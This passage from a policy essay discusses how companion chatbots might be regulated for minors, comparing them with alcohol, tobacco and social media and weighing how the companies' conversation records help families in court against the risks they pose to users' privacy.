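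One model can also be a tool and a companion within the same conversation, whereas an alcoholic drink doesn't change category while someone is drinking it. Rules based on product type therefore either miss ChatGPT or, as EFF warns about the GUARD Act, risk blocking teenagers from a shop's customer service chat. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes regulating the mode instead. Chatbots would start in a non-personified mode that could still help with homework but wouldn't act like a friend. If legislators adopt this approach, the rules for companions and assistants will converge for minors.

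Social media is the closest precedent for companion chatbots. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, finds that its age restrictions and limits on addictive design carry over to companions. But the precedent doesn't cover the social power that companies gain when millions of people confide in their products, or the effects on a society in which many people do so. Neither harm has an individual victim who could sue.

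The last difference may matter most. A chatbot company usually has a record of every conversation, and cigarette makers had nothing like it. Bernstein points out that companies already collect this information for their own purposes, so reporting it would cost them little. The records help families in court, but they can also endanger users. Ambrose warns that giving parents access to chat logs could expose a gay teenager whose parents are hostile. If researchers could study the records with proper safeguards, they might settle the dispute over harm within a few years, and any of the four forecasts could then change quickly.
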